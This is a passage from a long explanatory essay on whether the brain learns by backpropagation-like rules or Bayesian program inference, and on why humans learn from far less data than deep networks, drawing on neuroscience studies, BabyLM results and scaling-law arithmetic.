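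Francioni and colleagues could also extend their experiment by swapping a neuron from P+ to P− partway through. An individual error signal in its dendrites should switch sign once the mouse had learned the new arrangement. A signal that merely reflected the neuron's own accelerating spikes would switch immediately, because the error would now rise whenever the neuron became more active. The researchers could also give one P+ neuron four times as much influence as another. Its signal should then be about four times as large under backpropagation, but the same size under a rule that uses only the sign. Finally, they could inhibit the dendrites only when errors change, to test whether that alone stops learning.

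### Classifiers and wiring diagrams

Another approach is to train a computer to recognize learning rules. In 2020, Aran Nayebi and colleagues trained many artificial networks with several different rules, including feedback alignment, and recorded how their weights and activity changed. A classifier could then identify which rule had trained a network it hadn't seen before. When the data were noisy or covered only some of the units, the classifier did better with records of activity than with records of weights. This is encouraging, because activity is much easier to record than weights in a living brain.

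Different learning rules should produce different patterns in these records. Trial and error with a scalar signal produces many random changes that don't affect the outcome, whereas gradient descent mostly changes what affects the error. With predictive coding or prospective configuration, a neuron's activity should move towards its new pattern during a trial, before its synapses change in a lasting way. A rule that doesn't use errors should change neurons according to which inputs occur together, even if the experimenter alters which responses earn a reward.

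However, a classifier can only choose from rules that someone has already programmed. If Byrnes is right and the cortex uses an undiscovered algorithm, the classifier would still assign it to the most similar-looking known rule. Researchers would need to check whether the chosen rule can reproduce the recordings in detail, and treat a poor match to every candidate as a finding.

Researchers could use connectomes, which are maps of all the connections in a piece of brain, to test what the rules predict about wiring. In 2025, researchers published a connectome of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, along with recordings of many of its neurons responding to images. The size of a synapse in such a map gives a rough estimate of its strength.

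| Learning rule | What a connectome should show |
|---|---|
| Close approximation of backpropagation | Feedback pathways whose strengths match those of the forward pathways |
| Feedback alignment | A partial match that develops with learning |
| Predictive coding with separate error cells | Two populations, with errors going up and predictions coming down |
| Scalar signal with trial and error | No need for feedback to match the forward connections |

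A match between forward and feedback connections wouldn't prove that the brain uses backpropagation, because neurons that are often active together may strengthen their connections in both directions for other reasons. Connectomes from animals of different ages, or from trained and untrained animals, would be more useful than a single map because they could show whether the feedback matched from the start or came to match through learning. A single map can already test whether synapses on one neuron follow different learning rules, since the same axon sometimes makes several synapses on one cell. If one rule based on the two neurons' firing controlled all of these synapses, a synapse on the apical dendrites should be about as large as one from the same axon on the basal dendrites, because both share a history of spikes.

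## Do brains represent probabilities and programs?

Evidence about how synapses change can't settle whether the brain infers programs. People who defend the view that it does often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that behaviour resembles the answers Bayes' rule gives, which experimenters can test by observing people and animals. The second is that neurons encode how uncertain the brain is, which can only be tested by recording from neurons. The third and most ambitious is that neurons search through structured hypotheses, such as programs. To show this, someone would have to observe the brain considering candidates that it later rejects.

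A brain could give Bayesian answers without representing probabilities, and it could represent probabilities without ever putting together a program.

### Bayesian answers without Bayesian machinery

People who judge an object's position from both sight and sound tend to rely more on whichever is more reliable at the time, as they would if they followed Bayes' rule. But Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, point out that the best action is a function of what one observes. A brain could learn that function directly, without calculating probabilities.

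Their example is someone looking for a bicycle in a crowded parking station. If a car blocks the way to the right, a person who has learned only which way to turn, given what they see, has to learn again, while a person who represents the bicycle's probable locations can keep those and change only the route. Quick adaptation to changes in the consequences of each choice is therefore better evidence of represented uncertainty than good performance on a familiar task. Koblinger and colleagues accept that the brain represents uncertainty about whatever it is currently deciding, but they think there isn't enough behavioural evidence that it does so for everything it perceives.

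The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers raised a more basic objection in a debate with Tenenbaum, described in Scientific American's *Are Brains Bayesian?* He argued that Bayesian models can reproduce almost any behaviour if the modeller adjusts the priors, and that evolution made brains good enough rather than optimal.

For example, suppose a hiker sees a shape on a path that is four times as likely to look that way if it is a stick as if it is a snake, and jumps anyway. Jumping is the best choice if the prior odds of a snake, multiplied by how much worse a bite is than a needless jump, exceed 4. The hiker might think snakes and sticks are equally common and a bite is 10 times as bad, or that snakes are a tenth as common as sticks and a bite is 100 times as bad. If the hiker stood still instead, we could explain that by assuming different odds or a less harmful bite.

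People also depart from the optimum. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* reports that people treat their hearing as more precise than it is.

Replying to Bowers and his co-author in 2012, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues distinguished the Bayesian framework from particular models. The framework is a way of writing theories and isn't supposed to be refutable by itself, but a model with a definite prior can be refuted. Researchers can also measure a prior in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another. Departures from the optimum may show that people approximate Bayesian inference with limited time and memory, as the order effects in the number game suggest. This is a good defence of models that fix their priors in advance, but a weaker one of models to which researchers add a new limitation whenever people make an unexpected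 mistake.

### Adding up spikes

In 2006, Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget proposed that the activity of a group of neurons represents a whole probability distribution. They called this a probabilistic population code.

Suppose two neurons respond to an object's position. When the object is on the left, neuron L fires 4 spikes on average and neuron R fires 2. When it is on the right, the averages swap. If the spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, as is usual, each spike from L doubles the odds that the object is on the left, and each spike from R halves them.

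| Source | Spikes from L | Spikes from R | Odds of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 4 | 2 | 4 to 1 |
| Sight | 5 | 2 | 8 to 1 |
| Sum | 9 | 4 | 32 to 1 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from independent pieces of evidence, which gives 4 × 8 = 32. The neurons get the same result by adding their spikes, which neurons do easily. Expecting the object to be on the left four times out of five would be equivalent to two extra spikes from L.

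Edgar Walker, Ma, Andreas Tolias and colleagues tested the broader idea in 2020 with two macaques that sorted striped patterns into two categories. The patterns in one category were always close to a particular angle, while those in the other varied widely around the same angle. A pattern that looks slightly tilted from that angle probably belongs to the wide category if the view is clear, but the narrow category becomes more likely if the view is poor, because the monkey might have misjudged the tilt. A good decision therefore depends on how uncertain the monkey is about the angle as well as on its best guess.

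The researchers recorded groups of neurons in the primary visual cortex and calculated how probable each trial's activity would be for each possible angle. The resulting curves predicted the monkeys' choices better than a single best estimate of the angle did. This was true even among trials with the same angle, so natural fluctuations in the neurons' activity seem to have made the monkeys more or less sure of what they saw. But the researchers extracted the curves with an artificial network, and the cortex may not use the simple addition in the table.

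Echeveste and Lengyel (2018), in *The Redemption of Noise*, give some reasons for doubt. The addition works reliably only if changes in properties such as contrast scale the average and the variance of the spike counts together, but in real neurons their ratio often changes. Tests of whether the code stays simple had also varied at most one such property at a time, whereas many vary at once in ordinary vision.

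### One possibility at a time

Neural sampling is a different proposal, in which brain activity at any moment represents a single possibility. A brain that thinks an object is 80% likely to be on the left would be in a "left" state about 80% of the time. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) developed this theory for vision. On this theory, a neuron's responses to the same image vary because the brain is uncertain about what the image shows.

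Festa, Aschner and colleagues (2021), in *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*, derived a less obvious prediction from it. They assumed that each neuron represents the strength of an edge in its receptive field, the small part of the view it responds to directly. The signal it receives is the edge's strength multiplied by the overall contrast. If the signal is 10 and the contrast is between 1 and 2, the edge's strength is between 5 and 10. If the contrast is between 4 and 5, the range is much narrower, between 2 and 2.5. Seeing the area around the receptive field can raise the brain's estimate of the contrast, which should make the neuron's responses less variable even though the input to the receptive field hasn't changed.

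They tested this with recordings from 261 neurons in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetized macaques. They showed the monkeys photographs that either roughly filled the receptive field or extended well beyond it. The ratio of the spike count's variance to its average fell from 1.22 for small images to 1.15 for large ones. The ratio changed significantly in 127 neurons and fell in 91% of them. In an awake macaque, it was about 26% lower for images larger than the receptive field than for smaller ones that produced the same number of spikes.

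The effect was in the direction the model predicted, but much weaker. Festa and colleagues suggest that other sources of uncertainty in real neurons partly hide it. They also note that networks stabilized by inhibition reproduce many of the same changes, so the circuit could become steadier without sampling. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* offers another possibility, that uncertainty corresponds to fluctuations in how strongly a neuron responds overall.

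One study compared the codes directly in the rat hippocampus. As a rat runs, the activity of its place cells traces a path from just behind the animal to somewhere ahead of it, six to ten times a second. The rat's future position is less certain than its present one, so uncertainty should grow during each sweep. In *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences*, Ujfalussy, Orbán and Peyrache (2022) simulated the recordings that each of four codes would produce and compared them with data from four rats in a large open arena.

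They found that each sweep followed one possible path, with no sign that the cells represented a whole distribution at any moment. The paths varied more the further ahead they went, and successive sweeps tended to go in different directions, which covers the possibilities efficiently. This is good evidence for sampling in one part of the brain, and a path through space is a hypothesis with some structure. But the hippocampus may use a different code from the visual cortex, and a path is much simpler than a program.

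### Expectations across the mouse brain

Bayesian inference also needs a prior. The International Brain Laboratory, whose member labs run the same experiment and pool their data, looked for one throughout the mouse brain. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings from 139 mice, covering 242 brain regions.

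The mice turned a wheel to show whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or the right. The pattern appeared on one side with 80% probability for 20 to 100 trials, and then the favoured side switched without warning. On some trials the pattern had no contrast and was invisible, so the mice could only use what they had learned about the sides. They were right on 58.7% of these trials. A simulated observer that estimated the probability of each side as well as possible, and chose each side with that probability, was right on 61.1%.

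The researchers could predict that ideal estimate from activity just before the pattern appeared in 73 regions, or 30.2%. A stricter analysis, which added imaging of the cortex's surface and corrected for the number of regions tested, gave 24.0%. The regions included some that control movement and some that handle the earliest stages of vision. Because slow drifts in a recording can look like slow changes in expectation, the researchers compared each result with 1,000 simulated sessions that the mouse had never experienced. The mice's posture and eye movements couldn't fully explain the signals.

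Expectations appear in surprisingly many brain regions, which counts against the idea that the brain adds its prior only when it makes a decision. But the prior doesn't necessarily change what every region does. For example, in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024) could tell from activity in a mouse's auditory cortex which sound it had heard, regardless of which reward it expected.

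The mice's behaviour best fitted a running average of their own recent choices, not the ideal calculation. In this average, each choice moves the estimate a little under a fifth of the way towards the chosen side, so four choices to the right in a row would raise the estimate for the right from 50% to a little over 75%. The average treats mistaken choices like correct ones, and the mice did worse after mistakes. Yet at best it performs only 1.9% worse than the ideal, so a simple update rule can look nearly Bayesian. The brain-wide signal also reflected the running average more closely than the ideal estimate.

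Findling and colleagues found that their data met two requirements of population codes. They couldn't easily test sampling, partly because a prior over two outcomes is too simple to distinguish the codes.

### Shapes, melodies and the shortest description

None of this concerns programs. The best-known evidence that brains represent them comes from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues. They argue that people compress what they see and hear using a language of thought, an internal system of symbols that combine by rules.

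In 2021, Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and colleagues showed people six four-sided shapes. Five were the same apart from their size and rotation, and the sixth had one corner out of place. People found the sixth easily when the other shapes were squares or rectangles, and made many more mistakes when the other shapes were irregular. French adults, young children, and adults in rural Namibia with little or no schooling all showed this pattern. Baboons that had learned to pick the odd one out among other pictures showed no advantage for regular shapes. A standard model of the visual system fitted the baboons' results, but fitting the human results required a model that included properties such as right angles and parallel sides.

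The researchers suggested that this sensitivity might be uniquely human. But in 2025, Andreas Nieder's group reported that trained crows also did better with more regular shapes. The comparison with artificial networks has changed too, since Declan Campbell and colleagues found in 2024 that larger pre-trained networks treat shapes more like people do. Even if baboons and people do differ, recognizing right angles isn't the same as writing a program to draw them.

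The sequence experiments test the idea of a program more closely. Consider a simplified language in which naming a note costs one unit and so does an instruction to repeat something:

| 16-note sequence | Shortest description | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ABABABABABABABAB | Repeat 8 times: A, B | 3 |
| AABBABABAABBABAB | Repeat twice: A, A, B, B, then repeat twice: A, B | 8 |
| A sequence with no pattern | List every note | 16 |

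If people store sequences in something like this form, a sequence with a longer description should be harder to remember, even though all three have the same number of notes. Fosca Al Roumi, Dehaene and colleagues tested this in 2023 with sequences of 16 sounds made from two tones, using fMRI and MEG. As the shortest description of a sequence in their own, richer language got longer, activity increased in a brain network that included parts of the temporal, frontal and parietal cortex and the cerebellum. This network overlapped much more with the regions people use for arithmetic than with the regions they use for spoken or written language.

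This could be because harder tasks produce more activity. The response to an occasional wrong note is more informative because it was instead weaker in sequences with longer descriptions, which suggests that people had less definite expectations about those sequences. But any system that predicts regular sequences more easily could behave like this, whether or not it stores a program. The length of a sequence's description also depends on which instructions the researchers put in the language, a problem that also affects the program learners described earlier.

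### Reusable parts

Several recordings suggest that the brain builds new things out of old pieces, as programs do.

In 2022, Yang Xie, Liping Wang and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in the prefrontal cortex of macaques that had to remember two or three locations in order. The neurons stored the first, second and third locations in different subspaces, which are patterns of joint activity that can vary independently. For example, the sum of two neurons' firing rates could represent the first location and the difference could represent the second. Rates of 7 and 3 would then store the values 10 and 4. Changing the rates to 8 and 4 would change the first value to 12 and keep the second at 4. Both neurons help store both locations, yet the two memories don't interfere. The same code also worked for new sequences, because each position in the order has its own subspace.

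Wang's group later trained macaques to remember a sequence of locations and then, on a signal, recall it either forwards or backwards. In 2024, they reported that when the monkeys reversed the order, the remembered locations moved from one subspace of neural activity to another through temporary ones. Programmers often swap the values of two variables in much the same way, by holding one value in a temporary variable. This is the closest that recordings have come to showing neurons carrying out the steps of a program, though the monkeys had practised the operation many times and didn't have to discover it.

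The designers of BPL had suggested looking in the premotor cortex for something like the model's pen strokes. In a 2025 preprint, Lucas Tian, Winrich Freiwald and colleagues, including Tenenbaum, reported finding this in macaques that learned to draw. Activity in the ventral premotor cortex represented the type of stroke a monkey was planning, regardless of the stroke's size or position, including when the monkey combined strokes in new sequences. No other motor or frontal area they recorded had all of these properties.

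Different tasks can also share parts. Sina Tafazoli, Timothy Buschman and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks in which they judged either the colour or the shape of an image and answered with an eye movement. Two of the tasks used the same colour judgement, and two used the same pair of responses. The monkeys' brains represented colour in the same subspace in both colour tasks, and also reused a subspace for the shared responses. As a monkey worked out which task it was doing, the relevant subspaces became more active.

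We would expect all of this from a brain that composes programs, but also from one that learned by gradient descent. Artificial networks trained on several tasks reuse parts in a similar way, which was one reason researchers looked for shared subspaces in monkeys.

### Looking for a search

Evidence of a search would have to show the brain trying out combinations. Hippocampal replay may be an example. In replay, cells that fired one after another during an experience fire in order again, much faster, while the animal pauses or rests. In 2010, Anoopum Gupta, David Redish and colleagues found that replay in rats sometimes followed routes through a maze that the animals had never taken, joining pieces they knew. Rao and colleagues suggest that such new combinations help train the cortex, much as engineers alter training images to get more use out of them. If so, replay could supply more data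 to a gradual learning rule rather than find the answer to a problem.

An experiment by Philipp Schwartenbeck, Timothy Behrens and colleagues (2023) comes closer to showing a search. People saw a silhouette and had to work out how to build it from a few basic blocks. While they thought, MEG recordings showed their brains representing one block after another in rapid sequences. The researchers interpreted each sequence as a hypothesis about how the blocks fitted together. The sequences started with the parts of the silhouette that were easy to work out, moved on to the uncertain ones, and gradually converged on the correct arrangement.

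This looks a lot like proposing and testing structured hypotheses. However, the researchers detected the sequences statistically across many trials, so they couldn't follow one person from a particular wrong idea to the right one. The recordings don't show the brain scoring each arrangement by its prior probability and its fit to the silhouette, as program inference requires. The hypotheses were also arrangements of a few blocks, without the repetition or variables that let a short program describe many different things.

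No published recording seems to have isolated a search through candidate programs, but the drawing task might offer a way to look for one. Experimenters could show a monkey an unfamiliar figure that it could draw with either of two sets of strokes, one simpler than the other, and then add a detail that only the more complex set can produce. If the premotor cortex searches, its activity should represent the simpler set first and then switch to the other before the monkey starts to draw. A network that had learned to go straight from figures to strokes might also switch sets when the detail appeared. But if the figure included the detail from the start, we would have no reason to expect such a network to represent the simpler set.

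## Why people learn from less data

This debate started with the observation that people need far less data than deep networks do, which brain recordings don't yet explain. The size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts, so researchers need to measure it before trying to explain it.

### Words and tokens

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, and that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. They run BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on a child-sized amount of text. Its website gives the example of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model trained on 1.4 trillion words. That is 14,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard, if the child has heard 100 million.

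Newer models are trained on much more text. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day. That is about 210 million words by the age of 18, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. (A token is the piece of text a language model works with, usually a little shorter than a word.) He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is his own estimate rather than a laboratory's published count. He calls the gap close to a millionfold, but a gap that large would require 200 trillion tokens.

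| What one counts | Person | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by age 13, against Chinchilla | 100 million | 1.4 trillion | 14,000 |
| Words by adulthood, against a recent model | 200 million | 10–100 trillion | 50,000–500,000 |
| All the senses, heavily compressed | 100 billion | 10–100 trillion | 100–1,000 |

The last row uses Patel's estimate that sights, sounds and other sensations would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Counting raw signals reverses the gap. In 2024, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits per second. A person is awake for about 380 million seconds before turning 18, and so takes in about 3.8 × 10¹⁷ bits. If a token carries 16 bits, the model's 100 trillion tokens hold 1.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, so the person receives about 240 times more data. Most of those bits repeat what the eyes were already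 seeing, so this ratio is an upper limit.

The ratio changes again if one compares only the learning that comes after childhood and pretraining. Patel says that a student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. The model therefore makes somewhere between 50 and a few thousand times as many attempts at each task, and it also practises many more tasks. But a pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once, much as a programmer would. The large gap therefore applies to in-weight learning, while in-context learning can look about as efficient as a person's.

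But models need a lot of training data to develop in-context learning. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on about as many words as a child hears don't learn robustly from examples in their input. They cite earlier work in which the circuits needed for this formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times what a 13-year-old has heard.

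None of these ratios strictly measures sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens has learned more law and chemistry than any 18-year-old, but it can still fail at things an 18-year-old finds easy. Nobody knows how much text a network would need to reach only the level of an ordinary 18-year-old.

### Learning to drive

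A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, or 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. By 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system. Those distances are 330,000 and 17 million times the teenager's.

In 2026, a critic of Steven Byrnes argued that prior experience explains most of this gap. Teenagers have spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, and driving lessons only adapt what they already know. Those 16 years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At the same average speed, Waymo's miles took about 70 times that long, and Tesla's about 3,600 times.

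Neither figure is quite the amount of data needed to learn to drive. Waymo's cars covered much of the distance after they could already drive fairly well, and the figure leaves out the billions of simulated miles Waymo trains on. Waymo also had to meet a higher standard. Its cars had to be safe with nobody at the wheel, while people with 20 hours of practice are among the worst drivers on the road.

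There is good evidence that prior knowledge helps people learn some tasks much faster. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues altered a video game so that players could no longer recognize its objects, replacing ladders, monsters and keys with meaningless textures. People took under two minutes to finish the original game but more than 20 to finish the altered one. In a smaller game, removing most of these cues barely affected an artificial agent, which had no prior knowledge of the objects.

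Byrnes agreed that a teenager's 30 hours of lessons can't be compared directly with Waymo's whole dataset, because the teenager also has life experience. But he argued that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then learn to drive from 30 hours in real cars. He thought that if one existed, somebody would have used it, since that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

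The critic accepted that some ideas are still missing but doubted that they are exotic. He gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. He also thought such a network would be too big to run on a car's computer. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion 4-bit parameters. The brain has roughly 3,000 times as many synapses.

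Companies have practical reasons not to build such a car, so its absence is weaker evidence than Byrnes suggests. But the critic's forecast still allows far more driving than a teenager gets. Counting prior experience therefore narrows the gap but doesn't show that anyone can close it.

### Patel's case that the gap matters

Patel thinks AI has improved mainly because companies have added more and better data, and that models may not have become much better at learning from each example. He treats reinforcement learning as a way of producing data. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the good ones more likely. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so companies also pay experts to demonstrate skills. He says each skill takes hundreds of experts, even one as narrow as producing polished Word documents.

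Patel also cites how quickly competitors catch up as evidence that data drives most progress. Openly available models trail the best private ones by only about four months, according to the research group Epoch AI. Competitors can collect a model's answers and train on them, but they can't copy the hidden tricks used to train it so easily. This argument is fairly weak, because training on a model's answers passes on its abilities however it got them, and training tricks also spread when researchers publish papers and change employers.

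Patel thinks current methods are useful despite the gap. It wouldn't be worth training a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, but a model can do that once and then use the skill in billions of conversations. Models could therefore automate a lot of common work even with poor sample efficiency. That weakness matters more in jobs that keep presenting new problems, and Patel would bet on more overall demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

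### Evolution as earlier training

Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare the human brain. Patel, like Marblestone, thinks it more probably did so by supplying good loss functions than by pretraining the brain. He argues that the genome is far too small for a baby to be born pretrained. At 750 megabytes, it is about 1/13,000 the size of a model with 5 trillion parameters stored at two bytes each.

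The best test of this explanation is a skill too recent to have evolved. Patel points out that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended work with robots after millions of hours of demonstrations. Evolution may have supplied general abilities that help, such as hand-eye coordination, but it can't have supplied the skill itself, because nobody's ancestors used robot arms. The genomic bottleneck experiments also gave networks a head start, but most of them didn't learn faster afterwards.

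Researchers can give a newborn animal and a neural network nearly the same experience, then compare what they learn. In 2023, Lalit Pandey and colleagues did this with newly hatched chicks and vision transformers. The chicks grew up in chambers where they saw a single virtual object, and the networks learned from simulated views of the same chambers. Both could then recognize the object from new angles. The networks didn't need whatever evolution gave the chicks in order to do this, though the task was simple and chicks grow up to do much more.

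### Richer senses

A child who learns the word "cup" already knows what cups are like, while a text-only model has to learn this from how people write about cups. This could explain much of why the model needs more words than the child does.

Byrnes and Patel both object that people born blind are about as intelligent as anyone else, although most sensory data is visual. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in well under 200 million words and still become fully capable adults. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, similarly notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that adding images to language models hasn't greatly changed how fast they improve with more data.

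These facts are strong evidence against the volume of sensation as the explanation. They are weaker evidence against the idea that words are easier to learn when they refer to something familiar, because a blind child still handles cups and a deaf child still sees them. Deafblind people are a harder case for this idea, but they too can explore by touch and learn from other people.

### Choosing what to learn

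A learner that chooses its own data can often learn from much less of it. Suppose a machine beeps for every number above some hidden threshold between 1 and 1,000. Someone who tries 500, then 250 or 750, and keeps halving the range will find the threshold in about 10 tries. Someone who is shown the results for random numbers would need hundreds to be equally sure. Children choose where to look and what to ask, while a language model in pretraining is trained on whatever text comes next.

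Gwern doubts that children choose what to learn from well enough to explain why people need less data. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and he spent weeks of his childhood making Mario jump into a pit because he liked the sound. But most of a child's choices last a fraction of a second, such as glancing at what an adult is pointing to, and a parent might not notice them.

BabyLM has tested parts of this idea. In 2025, it let models write text and learn from a larger model's feedback. Some entries beat the organisers' baseline, but scores were generally higher in the track without feedback. Teams have also tried giving models simple sentences before complicated ones, as parents tend to do, but this hasn't consistently improved results. Letting the model's own progress determine the order has worked better. So far, giving models some choice over what they learn from has helped only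 a little.

### Replay and imagined practice

The brain may get more from each experience by going over it again. Language models can also learn more from the same text by repeating it. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on four times as much new text. Further repetition helped less and less.

Some artificial agents go further and learn a model of how their world responds to actions, which they use to practise moves they haven't made. One, EfficientZero V2, played a set of Atari games for the equivalent of about two hours each. Its median score was 1.29 times the human reference score, although it did badly in games that required long exploration before any reward. In 2025, Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the game during training.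 Earlier methods had used 100 times as much data.

These results show that networks trained by gradient descent can learn quickly in small worlds if they spend more computation on each experience. Byrnes doesn't think replay eliminates the difference between these networks and people. He thinks someone lost in a memory is probably ignoring what is in front of them, so replay takes time away from new experience instead of adding to it. He also thinks the 40 million games AlphaZero played against itself should count as data, even if it could have simulated most of them internally.

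The brain can replay experiences during sleep, so at least some replay doesn't take time away from new experience. But nobody knows how many useful extra examples replay provides. Even if it quadrupled a person's data, a 50,000-fold difference would only shrink to 12,500-fold.

### More connections than experiences

The brain has far more synapses than experiences to learn from. It has about 100,000 synapses for each of the first billion seconds of life, and 500,000 for each of the 200 million words in Patel's estimate. By contrast, a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens has one parameter for every 10 tokens. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so the brain's size might explain why it needs so little data to learn.

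The study behind Chinchilla lets one estimate how much size could help. It described a model's loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. The constants A and B and the exponents α and β come from experiments. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

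For a fixed amount of computation, the best balance between N and D makes α times the second term equal to β times the third. With the original estimates of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the second term is about 0.82 times the third. An infinitely large network would remove the second term, so the third could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the loss. The network would then need about 8.5 times less data, since 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

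Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different curve. Dividing his lower ratio of 50,000 by 8.5 still leaves a ratio of about 6,000.

The calculation is a good reason to doubt that size alone explains the gap, but it takes a formula derived from ordinary training, with plenty of fresh text, and applies it to enormous networks that go over a small amount of text repeatedly. The formula also measures how well a model predicts the next word. Even small language models do that better than people, so people's sample efficiency may lie in learning something that next-word prediction barely measures. Byrnes accepts that the idea of the brain as something like an extremely large language model is coherent, but he rejects it, partly because circuits in the cortex look nothing like a transformer's layers.

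### Gwern's catapult

Gwern proposes that very large networks could generalize as people do if engineers trained them differently. He starts from grokking, an effect seen in small networks. A network learning arithmetic may first memorize its practice problems and get new ones wrong. If training continues long enough, it can find a general procedure that also solves new problems.

Gwern thinks ordinary training settles too early on solutions that rely on memorizing. Such a solution tends to sit in a narrow dip in the loss, where small changes to the weights make the results much worse. A general solution tends to sit in a wider valley. A learner that takes large steps will jump out of the dip, which Gwern calls catapulting, but can stay in the valley.

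He proposes training a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words of very varied text. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, would repeatedly rise and fall. He expects the network to do badly on tests for a long time and memorize little, then generalize much better than today's models. He points out that this would also explain why people know and remember so much less than language models.

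Gwern's proposal remains untested at the scale he describes. He labels it "unlikely" and says there is essentially no research on language models above 10 trillion parameters. He suggests a small first test on arithmetic, to check whether unusual learning rates make small models improve faster on the hardest problems. The proposal still uses gradient descent, so if it worked, human sample efficiency wouldn't require an unfamiliar learning rule.

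### Grammar from a child's supply of words

The BabyLM competition comes closest to giving models and children the same amount of language. Teams may train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Since 2025, the model may go through the text no more than 10 times. The fourth round began in 2026 and added a track for several languages (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4*). The latest detailed findings are from the third round.

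The main test of grammar, BLiMP, gives the model two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and checks whether it finds the correct one more probable. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compare the results with human performance:

| Learner | Correct on BLiMP |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
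| Best model, 10 million words | 81% |
| Best model, 100 million words | 86% |
| Individual adults | About 90% |
| Adults' combined judgements | 96% |

The best model trained on 100 million words, GPT-BERT, scores 36 percentage points above guessing on basic grammar, compared with 40 for a typical adult. A network therefore doesn't need trillions of words to come close to human performance on basic grammar. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. GPT-2, an older design that only predicts the next word, scored 75%.

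But the same networks do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front: "Is the boy who is smiling tall?" A simpler rule that moves the first "is" would produce nonsense. Children learn the right rule, but GPT-2 did hardly better than chance on questions like this, whether it had seen 10 million words or 50 million. Its overall score on a test of rarer constructions was 65% after 10 million words. Since children seem to reach adult-like grammar by about five, after roughly 50 million words, the number of words alone can't explain this part of the gap.

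Progress has also slowed. In 2025, entries beat the baselines in the 10-million-word track and the track with feedback, but Charpentier and colleagues report none that did so in the 100-million-word track, where the baselines included the previous year's winner. The most successful entries changed the network or its training objective.

Bazin and colleagues think that networks and children compute differently, partly because networks learn about equally well from Wikipedia and from speech addressed to children. This inference is less certain than the networks' scores, because such speech may not be essential for children either. Children in some societies hear very little of it and still learn to talk.

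### Recordings from one child

Other researchers have given networks what a child sees as well as hears. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network to match words with images, using 61 hours of video from a camera that one child sometimes wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking hours in that period. When the network had to match a word to one of four pictures from the recordings, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored about 67%.

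The test favoured the child's network because the pictures came from the same home. Its accuracy dropped to about 35% on pictures of unfamiliar objects against a plain background. It also learned mostly names of visible things, so the study provides little evidence about grammar or reasoning. But the study does show that a general learning method can learn the meanings of some words from a small part of one child's experience, without innate knowledge of what words are likely to mean.

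Emin Orhan and Lake trained vision networks on about 200 hours of unlabeled video from one child. On average, the best networks performed 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet's photographs.

### Little data and unlimited computation

Companies have usually found it cheaper to add new text than to make models learn more from each page, so current models may be far from the limit of what gradient descent can do with little data. In 2025, Konwoo Kim, Percy Liang and colleagues looked for that limit using 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a human upbringing.

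In one study, making networks bigger and repeating the text eventually led them to memorize it. Using about 30 times the usual weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and discourages memorizing, stopped this. Combining this change with averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks could match a standard method while using 5.17 times less data.

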